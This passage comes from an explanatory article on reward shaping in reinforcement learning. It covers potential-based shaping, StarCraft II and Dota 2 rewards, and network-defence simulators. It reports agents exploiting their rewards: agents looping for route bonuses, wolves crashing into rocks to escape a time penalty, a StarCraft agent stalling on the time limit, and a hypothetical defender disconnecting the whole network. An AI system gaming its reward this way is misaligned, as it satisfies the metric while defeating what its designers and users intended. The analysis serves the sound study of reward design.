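The cyclist had to ride the whole loop itself, but in an attacker–defender game the opponent carries out half of the loop and may benefit from doing so. For example, an intruder who gets in 50 times has 50 chances to copy a database.

### Paying for changes in a potential

The last column of the table shows a way out, which is to charge the defender as much for losing the machine as it earns for getting it back. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, put this in a general form and traced some well-known failures of shaping to rewards that lack it. The designer chooses a *potential function* Φ, which assigns a number to each state. For a move from state s to state s′, the agent receives, on top of its original reward,

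F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the learner's own discount factor. In the example, the potential is minus the number of compromised machines. With γ = 1, the defender gets −1 when the machine falls and +1 when it evicts the intruder, so a full cycle earns 0. Discounting does not upset the balance. At γ = 0.9, the intrusion costs 0.9 and the eviction pays 1, but the eviction comes a step later and so is worth only 0.9 at the time of the intrusion.

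The same cancellation happens along any course of play. Over three steps, the shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. After T steps it comes to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). The starting potential is the same for every policy, so it can't affect which policy is best. The final term vanishes if the designers set the potential of every terminal state to zero, or if play never ends, γ is below 1 and the potential stays within bounds. Every policy's return then shifts by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), and the ranking of policies doesn't change.

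The requirement that the potential be zero at terminal states is easy to overlook. Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss is worth −1, and the potential is the player's lead in pieces. Without discounting, a player who starts level and loses with a five-piece lead collects −1 + 5 = 4, but one who sacrifices that lead to win with the pieces level collects only 1. Setting the final potential to zero subtracts the five points when the game ends. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) works through the telescoping sum with distance to a goal as the potential, but its example omits this condition.

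A potential works best as an estimate of how good each state is. Lu and colleagues show that if it equals the state's value under optimal play, the agent only has to pick the action with the highest immediate shaped reward. A designer who knew those values would have no need to train anything, so in practice the potential is a rough guess, such as distance to a target. (In the Erdős–Selfridge–Spencer game, minus the weighted sum of the attacker's pieces would be a natural one for the defender.)

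Many learning algorithms keep an estimate of the return from each action in each state. Wiewiora (2003) proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that adding potential-based shaping to such a learner has the same effect on its updates as raising its initial estimates by each state's potential. This kind of shaping therefore acts as a starting guess that experience can correct, whereas the eviction bonus remains however much experience the learner gains.

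### Other bonuses

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other added reward may lead to suboptimal policies unless the designer can assume more about the environment. Lu and colleagues' version of the proof, for games, needs only three states. A player can go from state 1 to state 3 directly or through state 2. If the shaping reward is not a difference of potentials, the states can be chosen so that the two routes give different amounts of shaping reward after discounting. Suppose the detour gives 1 more, and the original reward is ½ for the direct route and 0 for the detour. The direct route is better in the original game, but adding the shaping reward makes the detour better by ½.

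The eviction bonus fails in this way. The defender starts and ends with a clean machine whether the machine stays clean throughout or an intruder gets in and is evicted, but it earns the bonus only in the second case.

By the converse, a bonus of the wrong form can go wrong in some game, but not necessarily the designer's own. For instance, the eviction bonus of 0.5 did no harm because the true reward subtracted 1 for each intrusion. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the theorem by describing all the changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies in a particular task. A designer who knows the game well therefore has more freedom than the general rule allows. In a contest, though, a bonus that was safe against an intruder who needs ten steps to get back in may be unsafe against one who needs only one step.

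### Shaping with several learners

Ng and colleagues proved their theorem for a single agent. *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) points out that researchers then used the method with several learners without checking that the guarantee still held, and it extends the single-agent results to this setting. Lu and colleagues, whose article was under review at the time, proved that potential-based shaping leaves the Nash equilibria of a game unchanged and that any other form of shaping may change them in some game.

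Each player i has its own potential, Φᵢ, with a value of zero in terminal states. Hold the other players' policies fixed and write Qᵢ for the return that player i can expect from a combination of actions in state s. Shaping changes this to

Qᵢ′ = Qᵢ − Φᵢ(s)

The amount subtracted depends on the state but not on the action, so the action that was best before is still best. Each player's best responses therefore stay the same, and so do the equilibria.

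Players can have different potentials or none, so designers can shape a defender's reward and leave the attacker's unchanged. In a zero-sum game, the two players' rewards then no longer sum to zero at each step, but their returns over a whole game still sum to a constant, so their interests remain directly opposed.

The potential must depend only on the state. If designers reward one agent when another does well, as some schemes for encouraging cooperation do, they create a new game. Garrido-Merchán gives the example of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If each player receives the sum of both rewards, cooperation becomes the only equilibrium. He accepts that this may be the right engineering decision, but argues that designers should report it as a change to the problem rather than as a way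 of solving it faster.

Shaping also preserves any flaws in the original reward. In the game with two machines, if the designers wrongly value both equally, the defender will still choose between them with equal probability.

### Speed, equilibrium choice and discounting

None of these theorems guarantees faster learning. A potential that rates bad states highly gives the learner a poor starting guess, from which it may take a long time to recover. *SAT-MARL* (Ritz, Phan and colleagues, 2020), a study of agents in a simulated factory, summarizes earlier work as showing that shaping may improve or worsen performance, depending on the scenario and the rule of thumb behind the potential.

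A game may also have several equilibria, and shaping can influence which one the agents reach. Suppose two patrols earn 2 each if both guard the north gate, 1 each if both guard the south gate, and nothing if they split up. Meeting at either gate is an equilibrium, since a patrol that leaves alone loses its reward. If the potential is higher near the south gate, the patrols will go there more often early in training and may settle on the worse equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán notes that Devlin and Kudenko had already stated this limitation.

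*An Empirical Study of Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Advice in Complex, Multi-Agent Systems* tested reward shaping in KeepAway, a robot soccer task in which one team tries to keep the ball. The potentials encouraged specific behaviour, such as staying a minimum distance from teammates or taking on particular roles. In theory, such advice changes only what the players explore, but this can affect which equilibrium a team reaches and therefore how well it plays. The choice of equilibrium matters less in a two-player zero-sum game, where every equilibrium has the same expected payoff.

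The discount factor can also cause problems. Ritz and colleagues used γ = 1 in their shaping reward but 0.95 in most of their learning algorithms, and they acknowledge that the guarantee requires the two to match. When they don't, the intermediate potentials no longer cancel completely, and each state the agent passes through leaves a remainder of 5% of its potential. If the potential counts pieces, the agent receives a small reward for as long as it holds them, which gives it a reason to delay the end of the game. If the potential is minus the number of compromised machines, the remainder is only a small extra penalty for intrusions. Ritz and colleagues judged the practical effect in their factory to be negligible.

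The original proofs also assumed that the potential of a state stays fixed during learning. *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) set out to remove this limitation. A more basic limitation is that the theorems describe optimal and equilibrium play, and nobody has proved that the deep neural networks in most current systems will reach it. An imperfect learner can still learn different policies from two rewards that have the same best policy.

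### Learned shaping rewards

Choosing a potential takes some insight into the game, so researchers have tried having a program learn the dense reward instead. In *ARMS* (Abboud and Gal, 2026), agents train on a learned reward in place of the original sparse one, while a second process keeps revising it. That process compares pairs of recorded stretches of play by how much of the original reward each earned, then adjusts the learned reward to rank them the same way.

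Abboud and Gal prove that in a game with no randomness, where the other agents' policies are fixed, an agent has the same best responses under any two rewards that rank every possible course of play in the same order. If this holds for every agent, the equilibria are also the same. But the proof assumes that the other agents' choices are predictable, and good play in attacker–defender games often requires players to randomize their choices.

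When players randomise, the sizes of the rewards matter as well as their order, and potential-based shaping preserves both. In the game with two machines, suppose the learned reward values machine A at 1.5 instead of 3, and B at 1 as before. The order of outcomes is still correct, with losing nothing best and losing A worst. But the equilibrium defender now guards A 60% of the time instead of 75%. Against an attacker who always targets A, its true average loss rises from 0.75 to 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 per round.

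*ARMS* tested its learned reward on a cooperative task in which agents on a grid had to reach one goal after another without colliding. When agents received their reward only every 20 steps, the learned reward clearly beat both the unshaped reward and a potential based on distance, especially with 16 or 32 agents. When they received it at every step, the learned reward had no advantage. The task also gave agents a small reward for stepping onto a point along their planned route, and some could collect it on half of their moves by going back and forth. Once agents settled into this loop, the learned reward was trained on few examples of anything better. More exploration during training reduced the problem.

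### The StarCraft II score

The best-documented comparison between rewarding wins and rewarding intermediate gains comes from StarCraft II, a video game in which two players mine resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings. Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) gave researchers a version of the game for training agents, with a choice of two rewards. One was 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss, which they describe as "the real reward that we care about". The other was the change in the score that Blizzard, the game's maker, shows players at the end.

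The Blizzard score adds up a player's current resources, upgrades, units and buildings, including those under construction. Mining raises it and losing units or buildings lowers it. Spending resources on a new unit leaves it unchanged, because the player swaps one asset for another. The score is not zero-sum, because it counts only the player's own assets. Destroying an enemy base earns nothing directly, and both players can raise their scores by leaving each other alone. Vinyals and colleagues expected the score to be useful because it is much less sparse than the game's result and somewhat correlated with winning.

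They trained agents with three neural network designs against the easiest built-in opponent, and counted a game as a tie if it lasted 30 minutes. They ran 100 experiments with different settings for each design. Even the best agents never learned to win a game under either reward.

The most successful agent trained on the game's result stopped losing constantly by flying its buildings out of range, an ability of its faction, the Terrans. The opponent then struggled to finish the game before time ran out. Since a tie is worth more than a loss, this improved the reward that the designers cared about, but it relied on the time limit and a weak opponent.

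Agents trained on the score settled on trivial strategies that avoided interrupting their workers' mining. Most kept the initial workers mining and built nothing.

The change in score is a difference of potentials, since the score depends only on the current state of the game. Without discounting, the changes over a game add up to the final score minus the starting score. If the designers had added this reward to the reward for winning, and counted the final score as zero, the best strategy would have stayed the same. They used it on its own, so the agent's objective was to maximize its final score.

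The full-game result reflects weak learning as well as a misleading reward. Building more workers speeds up mining and raises the score, but these agents were poor at collecting resources. In a separate exercise that rewarded only resource collection, the best agent averaged 3,978, while a novice human tester averaged 6,880. Most agents failed at this exercise because they never built more workers. A stronger learner would probably have built a large economy in the full game and still neglected to attack.

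Rewarding kills worked better where killing was the whole task. In one exercise, agents received a reward of 10 for each enemy unit they killed and a penalty of 1 for each unit they lost. The best agent averaged about 100, compared with 41 for a novice and 215 for a top-ranked player.

Pang, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft*, trained agents that could win, which makes their comparison of rewards more informative. One network chose every eight seconds between managing the base and fighting, and a separate policy handled each job. The agents picked from sequences of commands taken from expert games, and they trained against easy opponents before hard ones.

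Pang and colleagues found that the score and the win rate did not always rise together, especially against easy opponents. An agent trying to raise its score could ignore an opening to attack the enemy base and miss its best chance to win. Rewarding only the game's result worked well against easy opponents but relatively poorly against the hardest opponent that didn't cheat.

The best results came from combining final and immediate rewards. Every part of the system received a final reward for the result, with a penalty for taking too long, and each policy also received immediate rewards for its own job, based on counts of workers, buildings and soldiers. A slightly weaker version rewarded the fighting policy for the value of the enemy units and buildings it destroyed, which the ordinary score leaves out. The best agent won 93 of 100 games against the hardest opponent that didn't cheat.

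These rewards lacked the kind of guarantee that Ng and colleagues proved, and the other parts of the system also contributed to the wins. Vinyals and colleagues describe the built-in opponents as following narrow, easily exploited strategies, so a high win rate against them doesn't prove that the extra rewards would be harmless against a better player.

Later work relied less on the score. Vinyals and colleagues had suggested that the full game was especially hard to learn without information such as recordings of human games. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached the top human league in 2019, began by imitating such recordings. It then trained mainly on the result of each match, with extra rewards for following strategies that human players had used. Imitation let it win some games from the start, so it did not need a running score to measure its progress.

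### Subtracting the other side's reward

OpenAI trained its agent OpenAI Five to play Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five, mostly by having it play against itself. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains that the designers rewarded intermediate gains that human players generally consider good, such as acquiring resources and killing enemies. They then subtracted the opposing team's average reward from each player's reward.

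The opponents' reward was subtracted because many of these gains are not zero-sum. Two teams that collect gold peacefully can both earn more than if they fought, and when the same learner plays both sides, it may learn not to fight. After the subtraction, a team earns nothing from a gain that its opponents match.

In the eviction game, suppose the intruder gets 1 for each intrusion and the defender gets 1 for each eviction. Both earn 50 by repeating the cycle 50 times, so both have a reason to continue. If each side's reward is instead its own minus the other's, the defender gets −1 for each intrusion and +1 for each eviction. In this small game, the defender's reward is exactly the change in a potential equal to minus the number of compromised machines, so the subtraction turns a bad bonus into potential-based shaping.

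The subtraction cancels the gain from each cycle only when the two rewards are equal. If the defender receives 2 for an eviction and the intruder receives 1 for an intrusion, the defender still gains 1 per cycle after the subtraction and the intruder loses 1. An intruder that learns from its rewards would stop intruding, but a scripted one would continue, and the defender would maximize its reward by repeatedly letting it in and evicting it.

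Subtracting the opponent's score would have improved the StarCraft score in a similar way, by rewarding an agent for destroying enemy buildings, but an agent can still lead in assets without winning. OpenAI's researchers said they had modelled their rewards loosely on potential-based shaping and that its guarantees did not apply. The evidence for their choice is therefore their agent's record, which includes two consecutive wins against the reigning world champions in April 2019.

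## Action costs and penalties

Designers can also subtract reward for each repair, to make a defender use few disruptive actions, or for each second, to make an attacker finish quickly. Any such penalty sets an exchange rate between unlike things. If the penalty is 1 for restoring a machine and 0.1 per step for leaving it in an intruder's hands, one restore is penalized as much as ten steps of intrusion, whether or not the designers considered that comparison.

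A per-second penalty backfired in a pursuit game that went viral on the Chinese web. *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, an issue of the ChinAI newsletter, gives a second-hand account based on a Chinese press report. A wolf got 10 points for catching a sheep, lost 1 for running into a rock and lost 0.1 for every second it took. Hitting a rock ended the wolf's life, which stopped the time penalty. Over the first 20,000 training iterations, the wolves got worse at catching sheep and learned to crash into rocks instead.

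A wolf loses as many points for a crash as for ten seconds of running. Suppose a chase lasts 30 seconds, for a penalty of 3 points. A wolf that succeeds in one chase out of 20 averages 0.5 − 3 = −2.5 points, so it does better to crash at once for −1. A wolf that always succeeds averages 7. Chasing scores better than crashing only if the wolf succeeds more than 20% of the time. The penalties therefore suited a wolf that could already hunt, but they gave a beginner a reason to stop practising. This fits the explanation of one of the game's designers, who blamed too little training and reported that the wolves learned to catch sheep after more of it.

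### Price lists for network defence

Yawning Titan, the simpler of the two network simulators, has a much longer list of rewards and penalties, part of which Bates and colleagues reproduce. Restoring a machine reduces the defender's reward by 1, disconnecting one from the network by 10, and adding a decoy machine by 8. Doing nothing earns 0.5. The defender also loses 1 per step for each machine the intruder holds, but only when the intruder holds more than 30% of the network.

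Suppose the intruder holds 15 machines out of 50. A defender that does nothing earns 0.5 for the step, while one that restores a machine loses 1. The defender's only reason to act is to stop the intruder from taking a sixteenth machine, which would raise the penalty from 0 to 16 per step. The full reward has other terms that soften or complicate this trade-off, including a bonus for making machines less vulnerable. Bates and colleagues call the values somewhat intuitive but arbitrary, and say they found no clear justification for their sizes.

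The second simulator, CAGE 2, represents a manufacturing plant's computer network. *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (Foley, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes its three zones. The first has five user machines, the second has three enterprise servers and the defender's own machine, and the third has three operational hosts and the operational server, which the plant needs to keep running. Firewalls force the intruder to go through the zones in that order. The intruder starts with a foothold on one user machine, which the defender can't restore. On the other machines, the defender can look for malicious programs, remove them, restore an earlier clean state or set up decoys.

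The default CAGE 2 reward consists entirely of penalties:

| Event | Penalty | Equivalent in restores |
|---|---|---|
| Defender restores a machine | 1 | 1 |
| Intruder controls a user machine or operational host | 0.1 per step | 1 for every ten steps |
| Intruder controls an enterprise server or the operational server | 1 per step | 1 for every step |
| Intruder disrupts the operational server | 10 | 10 |

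Bates and colleagues find some of these penalties odd. All user machines carry the same penalty, although some are easier to break into than others. The per-step penalty for losing the operational server is no higher than for losing an enterprise server, although losing it puts the intruder one move away from a disruption with a penalty of 10. The penalty for an operational host is as low as for a user machine, even though the host is closer to the target. This low penalty might do no harm if the intruder takes another route, but it would guide the defender poorly if the intruder went through the operational hosts.

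### Five rewards and one common score

To find out how much the form of the reward matters, Bates and colleagues trained defenders on five rewards and judged them all by the same ground-truth score. They needed a common score because a return of 60 under one reward can't be compared with a return of −400 under another. The figures below are the ground-truth score averaged over the steps of an episode, and lower is better.

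| Reward | Yawning Titan, per step | CAGE 2, per step |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | +1 if the intruder holds no machines | +1 if the intruder holds nothing beyond its foothold among the user machines |
| Sparse negative | −1 if the intruder holds every machine | −1 if the intruder disrupts the operational server |
| Sparse positive-negative | Both of the above | Both of the above |
| Dense negative | −1 for each machine the intruder holds | Not used |
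| Dense negative with action costs | The same, minus 0.5 for a restore and 0.25 for a decoy | The default reward |

The last Yawning Titan reward is a simplified version of the simulator's own, with no bonus for inaction and no penalty-free allowance of 30% of the network. Its action penalties are still guesses. Bates and colleagues chose the decoy penalty by reasoning that wiping a whole machine must disrupt staff more than interfering with one of its services.

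Each training set-up ran 25 times from different random starting points, and each resulting defender was tested over 1,000 episodes. Training used two standard learning algorithms. PPO adjusts the policy directly, using an estimate of how good each state is, while DQN learns the value of each action and picks the best. The results below are for PPO unless stated otherwise. Training lasted between 0.5 and 2.5 million steps, depending on network size, and the whole project took about 1,478 processor days.

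### Results in Yawning Titan

For defenders that could scan, restore and place decoys, the table gives the average number of compromised machines across networks of 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 machines.

| Training reward | All move orders | Intruder first | Defender first | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive-negative | 2.00 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 4.50 |
| Sparse positive | 2.69 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 6.91 |
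| Dense negative with action costs | 6.21 | – | – | – |
| Dense negative | 6.29 | 4.13 | 2.98 | 11.75 |
| Sparse negative | 10.29 | 9.31 | 9.01 | 12.54 |

(The missing entries are deliberate. The published breakdown for that reward includes an average of 8.73 compromised machines in a network of five, which is impossible and distorts the figures by move order. The overall average of 6.21 would fit a value of about 1.65 in that place.)

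The 95% confidence intervals of the two best sparse rewards overlap, so their order could be due to chance. Both did much better than the dense rewards, though the gap is small in small networks and grows with network size. With two machines, an average of 0.92 were compromised under the sparse positive-negative reward and 0.98 under the dense negative reward. With 50 machines, the averages were 6.58 and 17.78.

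How good a defence can be depends on the move order. If the intruder moves first, it breaks in on 90% of steps, and the defender can at best clear the machine before the step ends, which gives a ground-truth score of 0.9. The sparse positive defenders reached this score in every run on the largest network. They also earned the full training reward of 100 points, because every step ended with a clean network and the reward did not register intrusions cleared before then.

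If the defender moves first, it can set up a decoy before the attack arrives, and the best possible score is 0. With this move order, sparse positive defenders placed a decoy on more than 99% of steps, averaged over all network sizes.

The random order is harder because the intruder sometimes moves twice in a row. On the network of 50 machines, even the sparse positive-negative defenders lost an average of 18 machines in this order, and the sparse positive ones lost 27. The best run under each of these two rewards lost an average of only 0.94 machines, so a good defence existed, but most runs did not reach it. No run under either dense reward averaged fewer than 27. Bates and colleagues recommend random order as the standard test.

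### Paying only for disaster

The sparse negative reward penalises the outcome everyone wants to avoid, the loss of the whole network, but it did worst because it gives the same return to every defence that prevents that loss. On the 50-machine network, the intruder makes about 90 successful attacks in an episode. A defender that undoes 41 of them ends the episode with 49 machines lost and no penalty. That is the highest possible return, so the defender has no incentive to restore a forty-second machine.

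When the intruder moved first, defenders trained on this reward had a mean return of 0.0, the best possible, even though the intruder held more than nine machines on average. Bates and colleagues point out that the signal fades as the defender improves, because a better defender meets the disaster less often. With a reward for a clean network, the signal grows as the defender improves, because the defender collects the reward more often.

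The fading signal explains less in CAGE 2, where defenders trained on the sparse negative reward still suffered almost five disruptions of the operational server per episode, so they had plenty of penalties to learn from. Credit assignment is a more likely difficulty, since each penalty came at the end of a long chain of break-ins.

In CAGE 2, the training curves for this reward also fluctuated less than those for any other reward, but it produced the worst defenders. A flat curve can mean that the agent has stopped learning.

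### Whether the prices were to blame

The Yawning Titan results don't support a case against action costs, because adding them made almost no difference to the average. Defenders trained with the dense negative reward, which has no action costs, did about as well as those whose reward included a cost for every restore and decoy (6.29 against 6.21).

The defenders did not exploit the dense rewards either. On the 50-machine network with the intruder moving first, the defenders trained on the sparse positive reward restored a machine on every step and ended every step with a clean network. The same behaviour would have earned a return of 0 under the dense negative reward and −50 with action costs. The defenders trained on those two rewards let the intruder hold an average of 12.5 and 10.1 machines, respectively, in the middle of a step. A defender can restore only one machine per step, so the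 intruder still held an average of at least 11.5 and 9.1 at the end, which implies losses of more than 1,100 and 900 per episode. Training therefore failed to find policies that those rewards already favoured.

In experiments by Bates and colleagues, positive numbers were not the main reason sparse rewards made learning easier, although all the rewards that did well included them. The researchers subtracted 1 from the sparse positive reward, giving 0 for a clean network and −1 otherwise, which leaves the best policy unchanged. On a 10-machine network, defenders trained on this version reached the best possible score in all 25 runs when the intruder moved first, as they had with the original reward. The researchers also tried the opposite change, a dense reward of +1 for each clean machine, and got results much like those of the dense negative reward.

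Adding a constant to the reward can still disrupt training. In the standard version of PPO, updates to the policy and to its estimate of how good each state is share one limit on their total size. If the constant makes the estimates very inaccurate, correcting them uses up most of that limit and the policy hardly changes. Bates and colleagues gave the policy and the estimate separate networks and separate limits, and did some further tuning. Constants between −0.5 and 1.5 then made little difference in the version without decoys.

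The dense rewards may have performed poorly partly because of their scale, an explanation the tests don't fully rule out. Dense rewards are much larger than sparse ones, reaching up to 50 per step on the largest network, and their size grows with the network, as the performance gap does. The published results with separate networks cover only shifted versions of the sparse positive reward. If scale is part of the problem, designers could fix that part by dividing the reward by the number of machines.

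The DQN results suggest that reward scale is not the full explanation, since DQN has no separate policy update to crowd out. DQN defenders trained with the sparse positive-negative and sparse positive rewards averaged 1.12 and 1.48 compromised machines, compared with 3.80 under the dense negative reward and 5.44 with action costs. With only two machines, the dense rewards did very slightly better. Large reward values can still disturb DQN in other ways. Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks (2023) tried several ways of rescaling the CAGE reward in *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents*, and Bates and colleagues described the results as inconclusive in the later paper.

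### When a sparse reward is too rare

The sparse positive reward was at a disadvantage in one Yawning Titan setting, where the defender moves first and has no decoys. The defender can't block the attack that follows its move, so a step ends with a clean network only if the attacker does nothing, which happens in one step in ten. Even a perfect defender therefore collects only about 10 points per episode, and one early in training on a large network collects far fewer.

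With 50 machines in this setting, the sparse positive defenders averaged 12.7 compromised machines, worse than the 8.3 and 8.8 under the two dense rewards. Only 2 of 25 runs reached the best possible score. The training algorithm may partly explain this. With 10 machines, 10 of 25 runs reached the best score using standard PPO, but all 25 did after Bates and colleagues separated the two networks and tuned the settings.

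This exception helps explain why sparse rewards did so well elsewhere. The reward for a clean network is sparse because only one state of the network earns it. But every episode begins in or near that state, so the defender receives the reward from the start and can learn from losing it. The soccer player rewarded only for goals begins far from the rewarded state. Bates and colleagues recommend sparse rewards only where they match the goal and the agent meets them often during training.

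### Restores in CAGE 2

CAGE 2 provides the clearest evidence that an action penalty changes behaviour. It deducts 1 for each restore and 0.1 for each step that a user machine is compromised. Counting only these two penalties, restoring a user machine increases the total reward if it keeps the intruder out for more than ten steps. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Bates and colleagues used, it takes eleven. If the intruder gets back in after five steps, restoring a user machine avoids a loss of only 0.5, which is less than the restore penalty, while restoring an enterprise server avoids a loss of 5.

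This sum leaves out what the intruder does next. The intruder has to pass through user machines to reach the enterprise servers, so clearing a user machine also delays all the losses further along. A defender that could predict those losses exactly would take them into account. A learner that is still estimating them has to weigh an immediate, certain penalty for acting against the later penalties it would avoid. Bates and colleagues suggest that this conflict biases the default defender towards restoring servers.

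The defenders' behaviour fits that suggestion. The figures are averages per episode of 100 steps.

| | Default reward | Sparse positive | Sparse positive-negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restores of user machines | 16.3 | 62.9 | 62.9 |
| Restores of enterprise servers | 57.4 | 3.0 | 5.2 |
| Restores of the operational server | 11.9 | 0.4 | 7.2 |
| All restores | 85.6 | 66.3 | 75.2 |
| Privileged break-ins on user machines | 4.2 | 20.6 | 22.2 |
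| Privileged break-ins on enterprise servers | 21.8 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| Privileged break-ins on the operational server | 8.1 | 0.3 | 3.9 |

The defender that was penalized for restores used more of them than the one that was not. The penalty seems to have affected where it restored machines rather than how often. It mostly left the user machines alone and restored the enterprise servers, where each restore made up for its penalty in about one step, and the intruder kept coming back through the machines it still held. This probably also explains the low count of break-ins on user machines, since an intruder that never loses a machine does not need to break into it again.

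The sparse positive defender acted earlier on the intruder's route. It used almost all its restores on user machines and removed malicious programs about 15 times per episode, compared with three times for the default defender. More than 90% of the intruder's privileged break-ins were on user machines, which have the least access to the rest of the plant.

The default defender lost an average of about 99 points per episode. At 1 point each, its restores would account for about 86 of those points, so most of the loss that training could still reduce came from penalties for its own restores.

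But these defenders differ in more than the restore cost. The sparse rewards also drop the disruption penalty of 10 and the different values for different machines, so the comparison can't show which change affected the restores. Changing only the restore cost would test its effect directly. The closest comparison is between the two dense rewards in Yawning Titan, where adding action costs hardly changed the average score. However, all the machines there have the same value, so a cost has less scope to favour one machine over another.

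### Judging the two defenders

The ground-truth scores were much closer in CAGE 2 than in Yawning Titan. Defenders trained with the sparse positive reward averaged 1.29 compromised machines, compared with 1.35 for the sparse positive-negative reward and 1.41 for the default. The 95% confidence intervals of all three overlap, and the largest difference is 0.12 machines in a network of 13, so these results are weak evidence that one reward protects the network better than another.

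The defenders rank differently on protecting the operational server. The intruder disrupted it 0.28 times per episode against the sparse positive defender but only 0.03 times against the default one. Foley and colleagues describe this server as critical because manufacturing depends on it. If the plant's owner cares mainly about keeping production going, the default defender performed better, and the penalty of 10 may have worked as its designers intended.

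Bates and colleagues suggest that the best way to protect the server, whatever else is lost, might be to sacrifice the enterprise machines and keep the intruder stuck near its target. They call this untenable in real network defence, with good reason. Each of those 22 break-ins on enterprise servers is a chance to copy data, and an intruder beside the server needs only one failed restore to reach it. Someone still has to decide how many enterprise break-ins are acceptable to prevent one stoppage of the plant, even if they would rather not name a number.

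The ground-truth score also involves a choice of weights. It counts a receptionist's computer and the operational server as one machine each, and adds nothing when the server stops working or the defender restores a machine. This makes the score independent of the training rewards, as Bates and colleagues wanted, but its weights are as debatable as those in the default reward. It also resembles the sparse positive reward, since both are at their best when the intruder controls no machines, so a defender trained on that reward has an advantage under this score.

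When Bates and colleagues scored the defenders by the default reward instead, the default defender had the best mean, at −0.99 per step. The sparse positive-negative defender was close behind at −1.01, and the sparse positive defender was further behind at −1.37. Both sparse defenders had better medians, at −0.96 and −0.97 against −1.09 for the default defender. They did better in a typical case, but some very bad results pulled down their means.

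The same weakness shows up in the ground-truth score. In their conference summary, Bates and colleagues say that the simplest sparse rewards consistently produce lower-risk defenders. The worst-case figures generally support this in Yawning Titan but not in CAGE 2, where the intruder held an average of 3.11 machines against the sparse positive defenders and 2.02 against the default ones in the worst 5% of cases. They attribute the CAGE 2 result to the greater chance of a disrupted server and think that more tuning might solve it.

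Their explanation doesn't fit all the published figures. In the behaviour counts, the sparse positive-negative defender suffered 2.56 disruptions per episode, against 0.28 for the sparse positive defender, and also made more restores. Yet it has the better mean score under the default reward, which penalises both disruptions and restores. The counts and the scores may come from different selections of trained defenders. If so, 0.28 is only a rough guide to how often the sparse positive reward leaves the server exposed.

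A bigger doubt is how strong the default defender was. Foley and colleagues trained defenders on the default reward against the same scripted intruder, and their best two averaged returns of −11.5 and −12.2 per episode. The default defenders in the later study scored about −99 per 100-step episode. The studies differ, though, in that Foley and colleagues reported peak results, told their defenders whether each action had succeeded, and gave them an extra reward for exploring. Differences in episode length could also matter, but they would explain the whole gap only if the earlier episodes had lasted about a dozen steps.

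The default reward therefore seems to allow much better play than its defenders showed in the comparison. A defender that loses 12 points can have made at most 12 restores in an episode, compared with 86, so it must defend the network very differently. Bates and colleagues used standard settings for their learning algorithms and did not search for better ones. This was a fair way to compare the rewards, and it shows that the default reward is harder to learn from under those conditions. It doesn't show that a well-trained defender would use restores in the same way.

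### Actions without a price

Bates and colleagues were surprised that defenders trained with sparse rewards used restores sparingly in CAGE 2, even though restores carried no penalty. In Yawning Titan, how often such defenders restored machines depended on the move order. When the order was random, defenders trained with the sparse positive reward restored a machine on 59 of 100 steps, fewer than defenders trained with either dense reward. When the intruder moved first, the sparse positive defenders restored a machine on all 100 steps, compared with 81 for defenders penalized for each restore.

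About ten of those 100 restores had no effect, because the intruder does nothing on 10% of steps, though the defender may not have been able to tell which steps those were. The other 90 all cleaned the same machine, because every step ended with a clean network and the intruder had to start again from its fixed entry point. If a restore takes a machine offline for one step, staff could never have used the entry machine. This policy's ground-truth score is 0.9, the best possible.

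Constant restoring might even be the right choice on a large network. If the defender loses 1 per step for each machine the attacker holds, and a restore costs c, constant restoring costs c per step. Giving up every machine on a 50-machine network costs 50 per step, so constant restoring is better unless c is above 50. On a network of two machines, the limit is 2, and an owner whose only server is at the entry point might reasonably set the cost of a restore above that.

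A real administrator would look for another solution, such as repairing the weakness the intruder uses or disconnecting the machine. The original Yawning Titan includes both actions, but Bates and colleagues left them out of their experiments. If these actions were available, and disconnected machines were safe from attack, a defender rewarded only for a clean network could disconnect every machine and then collect its point on every step, even though nobody could use the network. The original penalty of 10 for disconnecting a machine may be arbitrary, but it discourages that policy. Omitting action penalties is harmless only if every available action is fairly mild.

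Potential-based shaping does not solve this problem, because its rewards cancel over an episode, and the cost of restores should not cancel if they really harm the owner. It could still speed up learning once the designers have set the costs, although Bates and colleagues say it is an open question whether anyone can build a suitable potential when the defender sees only part of the network.

Designers can also limit an action instead of penalizing it, for example by allowing at most ten restores per episode. They still have to choose a number, but the network's owner can understand and check it, and the defender can't exceed it by doing well elsewhere. Bates and colleagues suggest a related method for future work, in which training keeps the average loss in the worst cases under a fixed limit.

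A defender would find any of these choices harder to check on a real network than in Bates and colleagues' experiments. The ground-truth score requires a complete record of which machines the intruder held and when, including break-ins that lasted less than a step. The simulator has that record, but a real network's owner has only incomplete alerts, which an intruder may be able to interfere with. Bates and colleagues therefore intend the score for use in training and testing, not during an attack.

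## Loopholes in rules, simulators and scoring

Designers can avoid bonuses and action penalties by rewarding an agent only for winning. But the rules of the game, or the program that simulates it, still determine which moves are possible and what counts as a win. If either contains a gap, an agent can win in a way nobody intended.

### Hide-and-seek

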